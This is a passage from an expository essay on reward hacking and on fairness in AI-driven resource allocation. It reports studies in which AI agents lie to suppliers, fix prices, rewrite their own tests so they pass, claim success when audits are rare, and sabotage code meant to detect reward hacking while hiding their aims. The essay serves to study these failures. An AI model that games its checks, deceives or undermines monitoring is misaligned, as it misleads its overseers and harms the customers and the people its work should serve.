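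That lie saved the agent 35 cents on every soda it went on to buy from the new supplier. It is less clear that dishonesty increases earnings over a whole year. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied, and Grok 4.7, which misbehaved in more ways than GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, earned much less than GPT-6 Sol. But *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and performed worse. The models also differ in business skill, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of honesty. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's balance, so most of the possible improvement probably depends on running the business better.

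Whether the lies count as reward hacking depends on what the owner of the machine wants. If the owner wants only money, as written in the instructions, an agent that lies to raise its balance has done its job. But Andon Labs calls the lying misbehaviour, and a real company would presumably want its agent to stay within the law. In that case, honesty is a goal missing from the reward, like the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and an agent that lies for a better price raises the written reward while doing worse on the intended objective.

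Collusion between agents raises the same question, but with different victims. Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* describes an arena experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its two rivals to charge at least $2.15 per drink and then sold at $2.14. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 price agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 2, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 broke 1. Price-fixing cheats customers, who may gain when an agent cheats its rivals by breaking the agreement, so the number of broken agreements is a poor measure of harm to the public. Cartels that hold are the more familiar worry, and Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed them in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

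The agents may also treat the simulation as a game. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* notes that a model can rationalise misconduct if it doesn't think it is affecting real people. But Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes stayed honest because of the same belief, reasoning that the simulation might punish collusion. Its conduct towards real suppliers could therefore be better or worse than its conduct in the simulation.

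In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when a business loses money. Agent-run companies often went bankrupt in their simulated economy. Financial pressure changed which tools the agents chose and how often they used them, and the ways out that the researchers gave struggling agents were often harmful. These agents, too, were tested but not trained in the simulation. If losses push agents towards whatever still makes money, training that rewards profit should strengthen the effect.

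### Coding tasks with a rewritable evaluator

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. They used GRPO, with 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per step. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. During training, the models could take a shortcut by rewriting the tests, although their instructions never suggested it.

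Training went through three phases, in all five runs of each model:

| Training steps | What the models did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| About 0 to 10 | Often rewrote the tests, but into new tests that their own programs failed | Little reward |
| About 10 to 25 | Mostly tried to solve the problems | Few correct solutions |
| From about 25 | Rewrote the tests so that they passed whatever the program did | High reward |

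Training discarded the models' first shortcut because it rarely worked, and the models then attempted the real task for about fifteen steps before settling on a better shortcut. Lock-in in the gridworlds looked like a failure to try anything else, whereas these models had tried the honest approach and rarely earned reward for it.

Rewriting the tests successfully and solving the problem correctly both earn 3.5 points, but a model may succeed at one more often than the other. When Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini without access to the tests, it solved 15.2% of new LeetCode problems. If all its programs compiled, it would average 0.5 + 0.152 × 3 ≈ 0.96 points. A model that can reliably rewrite the tests so that they pass averages close to 3.5. The shortcut was therefore the better policy under the written reward for a model of this ability, and it would only have tied for a model that could solve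 every problem.

GRPO also gives a shortcut more weight when honest successes are rare. Suppose one attempt in a group of 16 passes by rewriting the tests, and the other 15 compile but fail. The rewrite's advantage is √15, or about 3.87. If four of the other attempts solve the problem honestly, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards both rise, and the rewrite's advantage falls to about 1.48. The four honest attempts receive the same advantage, so training also reinforces solving the problem. But when the model rarely solves a problem, most groups contain no honest solution to reinforce.

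Wu and Tang tested the role of scarcity in two ways. They first replaced the problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini kept solving these and never returned to rewriting the tests, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still did. In the second test, they capped the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10 of the 256 attempts in a step. Both models returned to rewriting the tests sooner when the cap was lower.

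The second experiment is the stronger evidence because it changed how much reward was available for honest work but kept the problems the same. It also casts some doubt on another of Wu and Tang's suggestions, that the period of honest work taught the models what a passing program looks like and so made their later hacking more effective. If that period were essential, shortening it should have delayed the successful hacks, but they came earlier.

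By the end of 200 steps, the shortcut had taken over. Wu and Tang measured how often the models rewrote the tests on new problems when they still could, and how many problems they solved when they couldn't:

| Model | Trained with access: rewrites tests | Trained with access: solves problems | Trained without access: solves problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

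Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, also rewrote the tests in 79.0% and 75.2% of cases, respectively. They kept more of their coding ability, solving 11.5% and 14.0% of problems without access. Unlike the other two models, they had been through reinforcement learning before the experiment.

Wu and Tang deliberately gave the models access to the tests. They don't claim that production systems are usually set up this way, and they acknowledge that restricting access is generally simpler than correcting the model. Many evaluators have subtler weaknesses that a developer can't remove by changing a permission, but the study doesn't show how quickly a model would find them.

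### How far cheating can distort a score

Much larger models also take shortcuts on software tasks, and this can greatly change their measured ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reports a time horizon for each one. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. In June 2026 METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

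The way cheating is scored can change the result substantially. Suppose a model honestly completes 30% of its attempts at tasks of a certain length, cheats in another 30% and fails the rest.

| Treatment of the attempts with cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 30% |
| Leave them out | 30 / 70 ≈ 43% |
| Count them as successes | 60% |

Only the last treatment puts the model's success rate above 50%, so only that one extends its time horizon past tasks of this length. If success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, the task length at which they cross 50% can shift by many hours.

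None of the three figures can be taken as the true one. Counting every cheat as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting every cheat as a failure assumes it couldn't have done the work honestly, which may be false for some tasks. METR also considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so neither of the higher figures can be relied on. Because METR tested the model without training it on these tasks, the scores can't show where it learned to cheat.

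### Whether learned shortcuts spread

A model that has learned one shortcut might look for others, or it might start to misbehave in ways that earn no reward. The evidence for the first possibility comes from work that IBM researchers and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training environments, each with a built-in loophole.

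In one experiment, the models received harmful and harmless requests written in different styles. They learned to behave safely when the style made a request look like a test, and unsafely otherwise. In another, the models were rewarded for writing summaries that shared words with a reference text, so they produced summaries that scored well but read badly. In a third, the models could tamper with the record of their own score.

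The remaining environment asked the models to answer questions and then report whether their answers were correct, with occasional audits. When audits were rare, the models learned to claim success every time. The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct with invented numbers. Suppose a claim of success earns 1 point, a false claim that an audit exposes loses 4, and admitting a mistake earns nothing. If the program audits a fraction a of the answers, a false claim earns on average

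$$(1 - a) \times 1 - a \times 4 = 1 - 5a$$

so lying pays whenever the program audits fewer than one answer in five.

The researchers then tested whether the cheating spread. Models that had learned one exploit tended to use others without further training, and they discovered new ones faster when training continued. A second model trained on the outputs of one that cheated also cheated more. IBM Research doesn't say how large any of these effects were, so it is hard to tell whether the models learned a general habit of cheating or only a slight tendency. It also claims that the exploits go beyond ordinary reward hacking because they can arise even under a correct reward. This doesn't fit some of the environments well, such as one that rewards summaries for shared words, which is an incorrect measure of their quality.

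In Anthropic's study *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to do worse on tests of conduct unrelated to passing programming tasks, such as whether it would cooperate with malicious users.

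When the researchers asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. When they asked it about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats but left much of the misbehaviour in place on agent tasks, so a developer who checked only the chats would have missed it.

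MacDiarmid and colleagues arranged for the hacking to happen by supplying knowledge of the hacks and picking vulnerable tasks. Their results are therefore evidence of what may follow once a model learns to hack on a large scale, but they provide very little evidence of how often production training leads to that.

Another objection is that heavy training on cheating might simply damage the model, so that it does badly on all tests, including tests of conduct. Training on cheating can do such damage. After training with access to the tests, Wu and Tang's Phi-4-mini solved 57.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark, compared with 68.2% after training without access. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) examines this objection in models that misbehave after fine-tuning on examples of bad behaviour. Some of its results are consistent with the objection, since larger losses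 of ability tended to go with larger changes in behaviour. But the paper also compares each model with a control trained with the same settings and random seed, differing only in the content of the examples. The models trained on bad examples changed more than their controls, so loss of ability can't be the whole explanation. These models learned by imitating written examples, though, and reinforcement learning might work differently.

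In some runs, MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear. If cheating had led to wider misbehaviour by damaging the model, telling it that cheating was acceptable should have made little difference. The result suggests that the misbehaviour spreads partly because the model associates this kind of cheating with bad conduct in general, and that the size of the effect depends on how a developer presents the task.

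Wu and Tang's measurements inside their models are compatible with this. They used pairs of sentences unrelated to code to derive one direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to taking shortcuts and another that corresponds to deception. Activity along the shortcut direction rose as hacking increased during training, while activity along the deception direction rose only modestly. Their models may have learned to take shortcuts without learning much about deception, but Wu and Tang didn't test them for sabotage or other wider misbehaviour.

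## The fairness trap in disaster relief

A fairness trap is an allocation task in which the plan that scores best, either at each step or in total, leaves some groups with little or nothing, contrary to the task's purpose. For example, a relief plan can help thousands of people efficiently while some districts get nothing. This failure is less obvious than that of a coding model that rewrites its tests and leaves the real problem unsolved. The term "fairness trap" is only descriptive, and researchers in relief logistics usually discuss the problem as a trade-off between efficiency and equity.

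The trap appears when supplies are short and some groups cost more to serve than others. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) gives the example of a disaster that knocks out the power grid. Crisis managers may send repair crews to urban areas first to restore power to more households quickly. The paper suggests that a more satisfactory plan might give rural customers some priority without too much harm to the population as a whole.

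Uncertainty about who will need help can have the same effect as distance. In *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand* (2019), a committee divides two generators between two coastal villages, A and B, where storms cut the power. Each generator can supply one house. The allocation that gets the most use out of the generators sends both to B. This could happen if, for example, at least two houses in B lost power every week, while one house in A lost power every other week. A generator in A would then be idle half the time, but without one, A would have no help in the weeks when it lost power.

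Neither plan is wrong if the only purpose is to restore power to as many houses as possible. The trap arises when the purpose also includes helping every community. Many relief agencies would say that theirs does, and some evidence suggests they fall short. *Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units* (2026) cites studies which found that post-disaster relief often widens existing wealth gaps between demographic groups. Relief can do this for many reasons, though, so these findings don't establish how often a scoring rule is the cause.

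### Two districts and 100 truck-days

Suppose a relief agency has 100 truck-days, each of which is one truck working for one day. In district A, near the depot, 10,000 people need aid and each truck-day serves 100 of them. In district B, 4,000 people need aid, but the trucks spend so long on the road that each truck-day serves only 40. Serving either district in full would take all 100 truck-days.

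If the agency sends a share x of its truck-days to B, the total number of people served is

$$10{,}000(1 - x) + 4{,}000x = 10{,}000 - 6{,}000x$$

A district's service rate is the fraction of its people in need who get aid. The rate is 1 − x in district A and x in district B.

| Share of truck-days to B | Served in A | Served in B | Total served | Service rate in A | Service rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
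| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 8,000 | 800 | 8,800 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 6,000 | 1,600 | 7,600 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0% | 100% |

If the written reward is the total number of people served, the best plan gives B nothing. A greedy agent reaches the same plan one truck-day at a time, because a truck-day in A always serves 60 more people than one in B. This is a simple case of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which a goal missing from the reward falls to its minimum.

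The trap depends on scarcity. With 120 truck-days, the agency would serve everyone in A and use the remaining 20 truck-days in B. With 200, it could serve everyone in both A and B.

But a greedy agent can still neglect B when there is enough for everyone. Suppose the agency has 200 truck-days, and the road to B will close after the first 100 are used. A greedy agent starts with A, finishes there just as the road closes, and ends with 10,000 people served and 100 truck-days it can't use. If it had sent the first 100 truck-days to B, it would have served all 14,000. An agent that searched more thoroughly would avoid the neglectful plan here because it scores worse, but in the original version that agent would still neglect B, because doing so scores best.

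### A bonus for the worse-served district

The designers might respond by adding a bonus to the reward, equal to a weight λ times the lower of the two service rates. As long as B is the worse-served district, which means x is at most 0.5, the reward is

$$R(x) = 10{,}000 - 6{,}000x + \lambda x = 10{,}000 + (\lambda - 6{,}000)x$$

The best plan still gives B nothing if λ is below 6,000, because every truck-day sent there lowers the reward. Above 6,000, each truck-day sent to B raises the reward until the two districts are equally served. After that, A is worse served, and sending more to B lowers both the total and the bonus.

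| Weight λ | Reward for giving B nothing | Reward for an even split | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10,000 | 8,500 | Nothing to B |
| 5,900 | 10,000 | 9,950 | Nothing to B |
| 6,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Tie between all plans up to an even split |
| 6,100 | 10,000 | 10,050 | Even split |
| 12,000 | 10,000 | 13,000 | Even split |

A weight of 5,900 therefore adds no fairness, and a weight of 12,000 adds no more than 6,100 does. A designer who tried weights of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 would see no change and might conclude that the bonus doesn't work.

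The critical weight also depends on local conditions. Suppose a landslide lengthens the road to B, so that each truck-day there serves 30 people instead of 40. Sending every truck to B would now serve only 3,000 people, or 75% of those in need. The total served becomes 10,000 − 7,000x and B's service rate becomes 0.75x, so the weight must exceed 7,000 / 0.75 ≈ 9,333 before B gets anything. A weight of 6,100, which produced an even split before the landslide, now leaves B with nothing.

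The best plan jumps because the total and the bonus both change at a constant rate, so a compromise is never better than both extremes. A formula with diminishing returns behaves more gradually. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, study a family of such formulas called generalized p-means. If N groups receive benefits $u_1, \dots, u_N$, the p-mean is

$$\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^p\right)^{1/p}$$

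At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks plans by total benefit. As p falls, groups with little count for more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the N-th root of the product of the benefits, and at minus infinity only the worst-off group counts. If the benefit is the number of people served in each district, the best plans are:

| p | Share of truck-days to B | Served in A | Served in B |
|---|---|---|---|
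| 1 | 0% | 10,000 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.5% | 9,750 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 28.6% | 7,143 | 1,143 |
| 0 | 50% | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Minus infinity | 71.4% | 2,857 | 2,857 |

The designers still have to choose p, and B's share rises more than tenfold as p falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Kim and colleagues warn that small changes in p can sometimes lead to very different policies. They propose computing a small set of policies that includes a near-best one for every p, so that the people responsible can compare outcomes instead of arguing about p.

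They also have to decide what to equalize. In the last row, the same number of people are served in each district, but that is 71% of those in need in B and 29% in A. Serving the same share of people in need in each district would require splitting the truck-days evenly.

Designers must also choose whether to judge fairness in each disaster or over many. Suppose a policy tosses a coin and sends every truck to whichever of two districts wins. Over many disasters, each district has an average service rate of 50%, as it would with an even split, but in every disaster one of them gets nothing. This policy earns the full bonus if the designers apply the bonus to the average rates, but no bonus if they apply it to each attempt and then average. Kim and colleagues note that designers generally prefer the second method when the result of a single run is what matters. GRPO scores each attempt separately,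 so a bonus written into its reward uses the second method.

*Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units* argues for long-run fairness where an agency allocates repeatedly and can't divide each item, since a single generator has to go to one place or the other. But getting priority next month doesn't help a district that has no water this week.

### A bonus for reaching a threshold

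Designers might prefer to reward meeting a clear standard, for example with a bonus of 3,000 if both districts reach a service rate of 40%. The plan x = 0.4 serves 7,600 people and earns the bonus, for a reward of 10,600, compared with 10,000 for giving B nothing. An acceptable plan now has the highest reward.

Training might still not find a plan that beats the greedy one, which gives B nothing. A plan that sends B 20 truck-days serves 8,800 people and earns no bonus, so it scores 1,200 less than the greedy plan. Only plans that send B at least 40 truck-days and fewer than 50 score higher than the greedy plan, and at exactly 50 the two tie, because 7,000 people served plus the 3,000 bonus is 10,000. If three attempts in a GRPO group give B nothing and the fourth sends it 20 truck-days, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73. The update makes the model less likely to help B at all, and lock-in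 follows, as it did for the boats on their arrow tile.

How likely this is depends on how the agent explores. Suppose it assigns truck-days one at a time and sends each to B with a probability of 20%. It will reach 40 truck-days for B about once in 280,000 attempts, and training will meanwhile lower that probability. A language model that decides on the whole division in advance, such as a 60–40 split, could go straight to the better plan. One such attempt in a group of greedy ones would get an advantage of +1.73.

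The weighted bonus doesn't have this gap. At λ = 6,100, every truck-day sent to B raises the reward, so even a partial attempt to help B earns more than no attempt. But the gain is only 1 point per truck-day, while a truck that breaks down for a day in A lowers the reward by 100 points. Random events like this could easily obscure the gain during training. At λ = 9,000, the gain would be 30 points per truck-day, and the agent would be much more likely to learn from it.

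### Ambulances after an earthquake

*Equity-Aware Ambulance Dispatch after Earthquakes*, a June 2026 poster by Sen Gupta, Saad and colleagues, models a larger and more realistic case, a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Shelby County, Tennessee, which includes Memphis. The earthquake causes 3,618 casualties in 201 zones and leaves eight hospitals working. Ambulances have twelve hours, divided into six periods, and can carry fewer than a third of the casualties.

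The poster describes sending ambulances according to proximity as the usual practice. In the simulation this left 79 of the 201 zones with a service rate below 1%. Sen Gupta and colleagues replaced it with a linear program, which is a calculation that finds the best plan when the score and the limits are all sums of the quantities to be chosen. The score is

$$\sum_{t,z,h,k} \theta_k\, e^{-\delta_k t_{\text{mid}}/60}\; y_{tzhk}$$

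where y is the number of patients in triage category k whom ambulances take from zone z to hospital h in period t. Each category has its own starting value, θ, and the value of moving a patient falls over time at a rate δ. The time $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the middle of the period in minutes. The program also has to respect a service floor, a hard rule that every zone receives at least a set share of what it needs:

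$$\frac{\sum_{t,h,k} y_{tzhk}}{D_z} \ge \varepsilon \quad \text{for every zone } z$$

Here $D_z$ is the number of casualties in the zone, and the floor ε was about 18%. The poster compares the resulting plan with proximity dispatch and with a first-come-first-served rule. It measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every zone has the same service rate and approaches 1 as service concentrates in a few zones.

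| Measure | With service floor | Proximity dispatch | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties treated | 29.4% | 28.3% | 28.8% |
| Service rate in the worst zone | 17.4% | 0.01% | 4.4% |
| Gini coefficient across zones | 0.337 | 0.539 | 0.259 |
| Survival score per patient | 5.09 | 5.03 | 3.77 |

Under the plan with the floor, every zone had a service rate of at least 1%, and survival per patient was slightly better than under proximity dispatch. The poster's headline lists the improvement as 2.0%, but the figures in its table give 1.2%.

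Sen Gupta and colleagues conclude that equity and survival reinforce each other. Their comparison can't establish this, because the new plan differs from proximity dispatch both in having a floor and in being optimized by a solver. The same program without the floor would have scored at least as well on total survival, since removing a constraint never makes the best available plan worse. The poster doesn't report that run, so we don't know how much the floor reduces total survival, if at all. The results do show that proximity dispatch abandoned 79 zones and still didn't get the best survival score per patient. It neglected those zones because it followed a greedy rule, and nobody has reported how they would have fared under the highest-scoring plan without a floor.

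The worst zone's service rate was 17.4%, slightly below the 18.0% that the poster calls guaranteed, and it averaged 16.44% over 20 random variations of the scenario. The inequality figures also conflict. In the table, proximity dispatch is the most unequal of the three methods and first come, first served the least. The labels on the poster's Lorenz curves, which plot the cumulative share of service against the cumulative share of demand, give a Gini coefficient of 0.148 for proximity dispatch, 0.252 for the plan with the floor and 0.509 for first come, first served. These figures weight zones by demand, so they needn't equal those in the table, but they put the methods in the reverse order. Someone may have swapped the labels for proximity dispatch and first come, first served, since exchanging them would give the same order as the table.

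The distribution of service among zones resembles the jump in the two-district example. With the floor in place, 100 zones had service rates below 20%, compared with 95 under proximity dispatch, and nearly all of the 100 were at or near the floor. The program gave these zones about the minimum the rule required and used the remaining ambulance time where it scored more. Similarly, a 40% floor in the two-district example would give B exactly 40 truck-days.

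The study uses a solver rather than training an agent. The solver computes the best plan in seconds from a complete description of the problem, so it can't settle on the first good routine it finds. The study is evidence about which plans score well and how a floor changes them, but it doesn't show whether a learning agent would find such a plan.

GlobalSpec reports on another planning algorithm, from researchers at Koç University, Polytechnique Montréal and the University of Vienna. Its developers say that including fairness in the plan reduced inequality in unmet demand by roughly 34% without slowing delivery.

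### Agents that learn to distribute supplies

Calling a relief agent equitable doesn't put equity into its reward. Jin (2025), in *Designing an efficient and equitable humanitarian supply chain dynamically via reinforcement learning*, trained an agent with Proximal Policy Optimization to decide each day which collection centres and warehouses to open. Its reward is

$$R_t = \log\frac{1 + \text{value of the demand met}}{1 + \text{cost}}$$

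The value of the demand met counts all the supplies people receive, wherever they live. The cost includes transport, which rises with distance. Sending the same number of kits to a nearby settlement instead of a remote one therefore increases the reward, because the value stays the same and the cost falls. The formula does not account for how badly off the worst-served settlement is.

Jin's agent has little opportunity to exploit this, because a separate procedure decides who gets the kits. It draws the deliveries at random and scales them down where they exceed demand. An agent with the same reward and control over deliveries would have a reason to neglect remote settlements.

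Other researchers have included equity explicitly. *CoRe-MARL* (2026), a study of learning agents that redistribute supplies, reviews several such attempts. One of them, a 2025 approach by Ahmad and colleagues, aims for efficiency, effectiveness and equity together, but it has a single central decision-maker. *CoRe-MARL* points out that in many real relief networks, individual centres make their own daily decisions with only local information.

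*Emergent Cooperation in Multi-Agent Pandemic Resource Allocation* (2025), a Stanford University student project by Brooke Ballhaus and Riya Narain, tested whether separate agents could learn to share. It simulated an epidemic in several cities, usually four, over 180 days. Surges came at different times, so a city with spare ventilators could help one that was short. Each city had its own agent, which decided every week how much of its stock to keep and how much to send to each other city.

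At first, each agent lost reward only for deaths and unmet need for ventilators in its own city, so it had no reason to help other cities. Ballhaus and Narain then added a bonus for giving, proportional to the number of ventilators sent and the infection rate in the city that received them. As they raised the weight of the bonus from 0 to 5, deaths increased from about 232,000 to 280,000. The agents already sent too many ventilators to places that didn't need them, and the bonus rewarded them for sending more.

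The version that worked counted a delivery only up to the recipient's shortfall:

$$\min(\text{ventilators delivered},\ \text{patients in hospital} - \text{ventilators in stock})$$

If a city has 50 patients who need ventilators and 40 ventilators in stock, a delivery of 100 counts as 10, because the city is only 10 short. The agents could now also observe other cities' hospital loads and stocks, which they needed to judge a shortfall. With both changes, deaths fell by 5.4% for agents trained independently with Proximal Policy Optimization and by 6.3% for a variant in which agents could also send each other small reward bonuses as thanks. Inequality between cities roughly halved.

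Ballhaus and Narain conclude that the capped bonus and the extra observations are both necessary. The extra observations alone raised deaths by 2–4%. But none of their eight experiments combined the capped bonus with the original observations, so the need for both remains a plausible guess.

The improvement also looks smaller beside agents that don't share at all. In a second set of experiments the cities could exchange vaccines and protective equipment as well as ventilators:

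| Policy | Deaths | Units transferred | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: share in proportion to need | 156,827 | 5.96 million | 0.037 |
| Fixed rule: never share | 177,903 | 0 | 0.070 |
| Deep Q-network agents without the capped bonus | 185,595 | 1.22 million | 0.086 |
| Capped bonus and thank-you bonuses | 198,293 | 4.93 million | 0.070 |
| Capped bonus only | 204,283 | 5.16 million | 0.069 |

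Cities that never shared had fewer deaths than cities whose agents had learned to share, and almost exactly the same inequality. The rule that shared supplies based on need did best on both measures, so sharing could help. The trained agents moved nearly as many supplies as that rule did, but evidently sent many of them to the wrong places or at the wrong times.

The capped bonus may be part of the reason. If two cities both lack ventilators and each sends ten to the other, both earn credit for filling a shortfall, although neither is better off. Ballhaus and Narain don't report whether their agents did this. They also tested losing 30% of every shipment on the way. Deaths under the trained policies rose to about 339,000 for most types of agent, and never sharing became better than even the rule based on need. Agents still earned the bonus for deliveries, and it didn't account for what the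 sender lost.

### Language models as allocators

Habits from earlier training will influence which plans a language model tries first in an allocation task. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma et al., 2025) tested 20 models as allocators without training them on the task. Each model handed out mathematics problems and research questions to twelve smaller language models of very different ability. The problems stood for job opportunities, so a recipient that got more was better off. More capable recipients solved more problems at lower cost, which gave the allocator a reason to favour them.

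The benchmark multiplies fairness by efficiency. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient got, and efficiency is the number of successes divided by the cost. If k of the twelve recipients share all the tasks equally, fairness is k / 12.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: give the task to whoever has had fewest | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
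| Rule: favour the most efficient recipients | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random allocation | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

GPT-5-High distributed work about as unequally as if five recipients had shared all of it and seven had got none. Random allocation outscored 15 of the 20 models.

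Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models are strongly utilitarian, meaning that they put the group's total output ahead of equality. The allocations were unequal, but they weren't very productive. GPT-5-High was only 14% more efficient than the rule that kept the distribution nearly equal, and much less efficient than the rule that favoured the best recipients. A model that put total output first should have done better. The models may instead have settled early on a few familiar recipients, as Gemma 2 settled on a few arms in the bandit tasks. They saw only the three most recent turns in full, which would have made it harder to learn who was good at the work. The two explanations predict different behaviour, because better information about the recipients should make a utilitarian allocator more efficient but no fairer.

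Multiplying fairness by efficiency also doesn't prevent neglect if neglect raises efficiency enough. Shi and colleagues chose the multiplied score so that an allocator couldn't get a high score by completely sacrificing one measure for the other. This would work in the two-district example. If fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the service rates, giving B nothing scores 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000, while an even split scores 1 × 7,000 = 7,000. But in the benchmark, the rule that favoured the most efficient recipients had a fairness of only 0.250 and still outscored every language model.

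A model may also favour total value even when asked to be fair. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) gave three 2024 models lists of how much each person valued each item and asked for a fair allocation. They measured total value as a share of the highest possible total. They measured fairness by envy-freeness up to one good, which requires that nobody would prefer another person's items to their own if one item were removed from the other person's bundle.

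Suppose two people are to share three identical items, and the first values each at 6 while the second values each at 5. Giving all three to the first person produces the highest total value, 18, but leaves the second with nothing. Giving one item to the second person lowers the total by only 1, to 17. This allocation passes the test because the second person values their own item at 5 and the first person's two items at 10, or 5 after removing one.

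The models tended to choose the first kind of allocation. On average they achieved 92–94% of the highest possible total but only 17–36% of the fairness standard. An algorithm that maximizes the product of everyone's values achieved 86% of the highest total and 100% of the fairness standard. The results hardly changed when the items went to siblings or company teams instead of unnamed people. As the differences between people's total values grew, the models' allocations became less fair, while the total stayed high.

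The models may have chosen these allocations without considering them fair. Cookson and colleagues told them to return only the allocation, with no reasoning. The easiest way to do that is to give each item in turn to whoever values it most, a greedy strategy that also maximizes the total. The behaviour also depended partly on the wording. When the prompt described the fairness condition as a purely mathematical problem, without mentioning fairness or allocation, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to it even where it reduced the total, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured the total.

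Models apply stricter standards when they are among the recipients. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told seven models, including the recent GPT-5.6-Terra, that they were one of four people sharing ten items, and asked whether they found their share acceptable or wanted to swap it. The models distinguished more sharply than people who had answered the same questions between allocations in which nobody envied anyone and allocations that met weaker standards. The same general pattern appeared when the recipients were refugees and when the items were disaster-relief supplies. Unlike the human participants, the models almost never accepted a swap that would benefit someone else but leave themselves worse off.

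These results are compatible with those of Cookson and colleagues, because rejecting a poor share for oneself is different from noticing that someone else has received one. They suggest that asking a model whether an allocation is fair is a poor way to predict how it would allocate. The two studies tested different models, so a direct comparison would require testing the same model in both roles.

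Evidence from language models trained on disaster tasks is mostly informal. For example, joynnayvedya's model page, *disaster-response-v2*, describes a 2026 hackathon entry in which an agent acts as an incident commander. The agent receives tickets based on real emergencies, such as the 2018 floods in Kerala, and for each one it chooses a team, sets a priority and writes a reply. The developers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 135 steps. The model stopped inventing rescue teams, but it averaged 0.636 on the final tests, while hand-written rules averaged 0.682.

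The page describes the reward as built to be "unhackable". The reward averages the scores of all tickets, then subtracts penalties, including up to 0.18 for exceeding the resource budget. In a queue of 15 tickets, ignoring one lowers the average by at most 1/15, or about 0.067. If a remote emergency would push the agent far over budget, ignoring it could therefore raise the score, unless the environment penalizes skipped tickets heavily. The results give average scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, so a ticket the agent always neglected would be hard to spot.

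## Whether the fairness trap is reward hacking

Even if someone caught the hackathon agent ignoring remote emergencies, they would still have to ask whether it had hacked its reward or had done what its designers wanted. The case for calling a fairness trap reward hacking rests on four premises:

1. The purpose of the task includes fair coverage.
2. The written reward leaves out fair coverage or gives it too little weight.
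3. Training leads the agent to the plan that the written reward favours.
4. That plan serves the purpose worse than another plan the agent could have followed.

In the two-district example, moving from an even split to giving B nothing raises the written reward from 7,000 to 10,000. If the purpose is the total served plus 12,000 times the lower service rate, the same move lowers that sum from 13,000 to 10,000, so the two rewards form a hackable pair. But each premise is open to an objection that succeeds in some cases.

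### Whether the designers wanted fair coverage

Abandoning a costly district may be a defensible way to help the most people. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, treat the choice of the "right" objective as a problem in itself, with efficiency and fairness as its two key issues. Their earlier paper, *The Price of Fairness* (2011), measures how much total benefit a fair plan gives up:

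$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{\text{highest possible total} - \text{total under the fair plan}}{\text{highest possible total}}$$

An even split between the two districts serves 7,000 people instead of 10,000, or 30% fewer. Someone who defends neglecting B can point out that the 3,000 additional people left without aid have needs that matter as much as anyone's in B.

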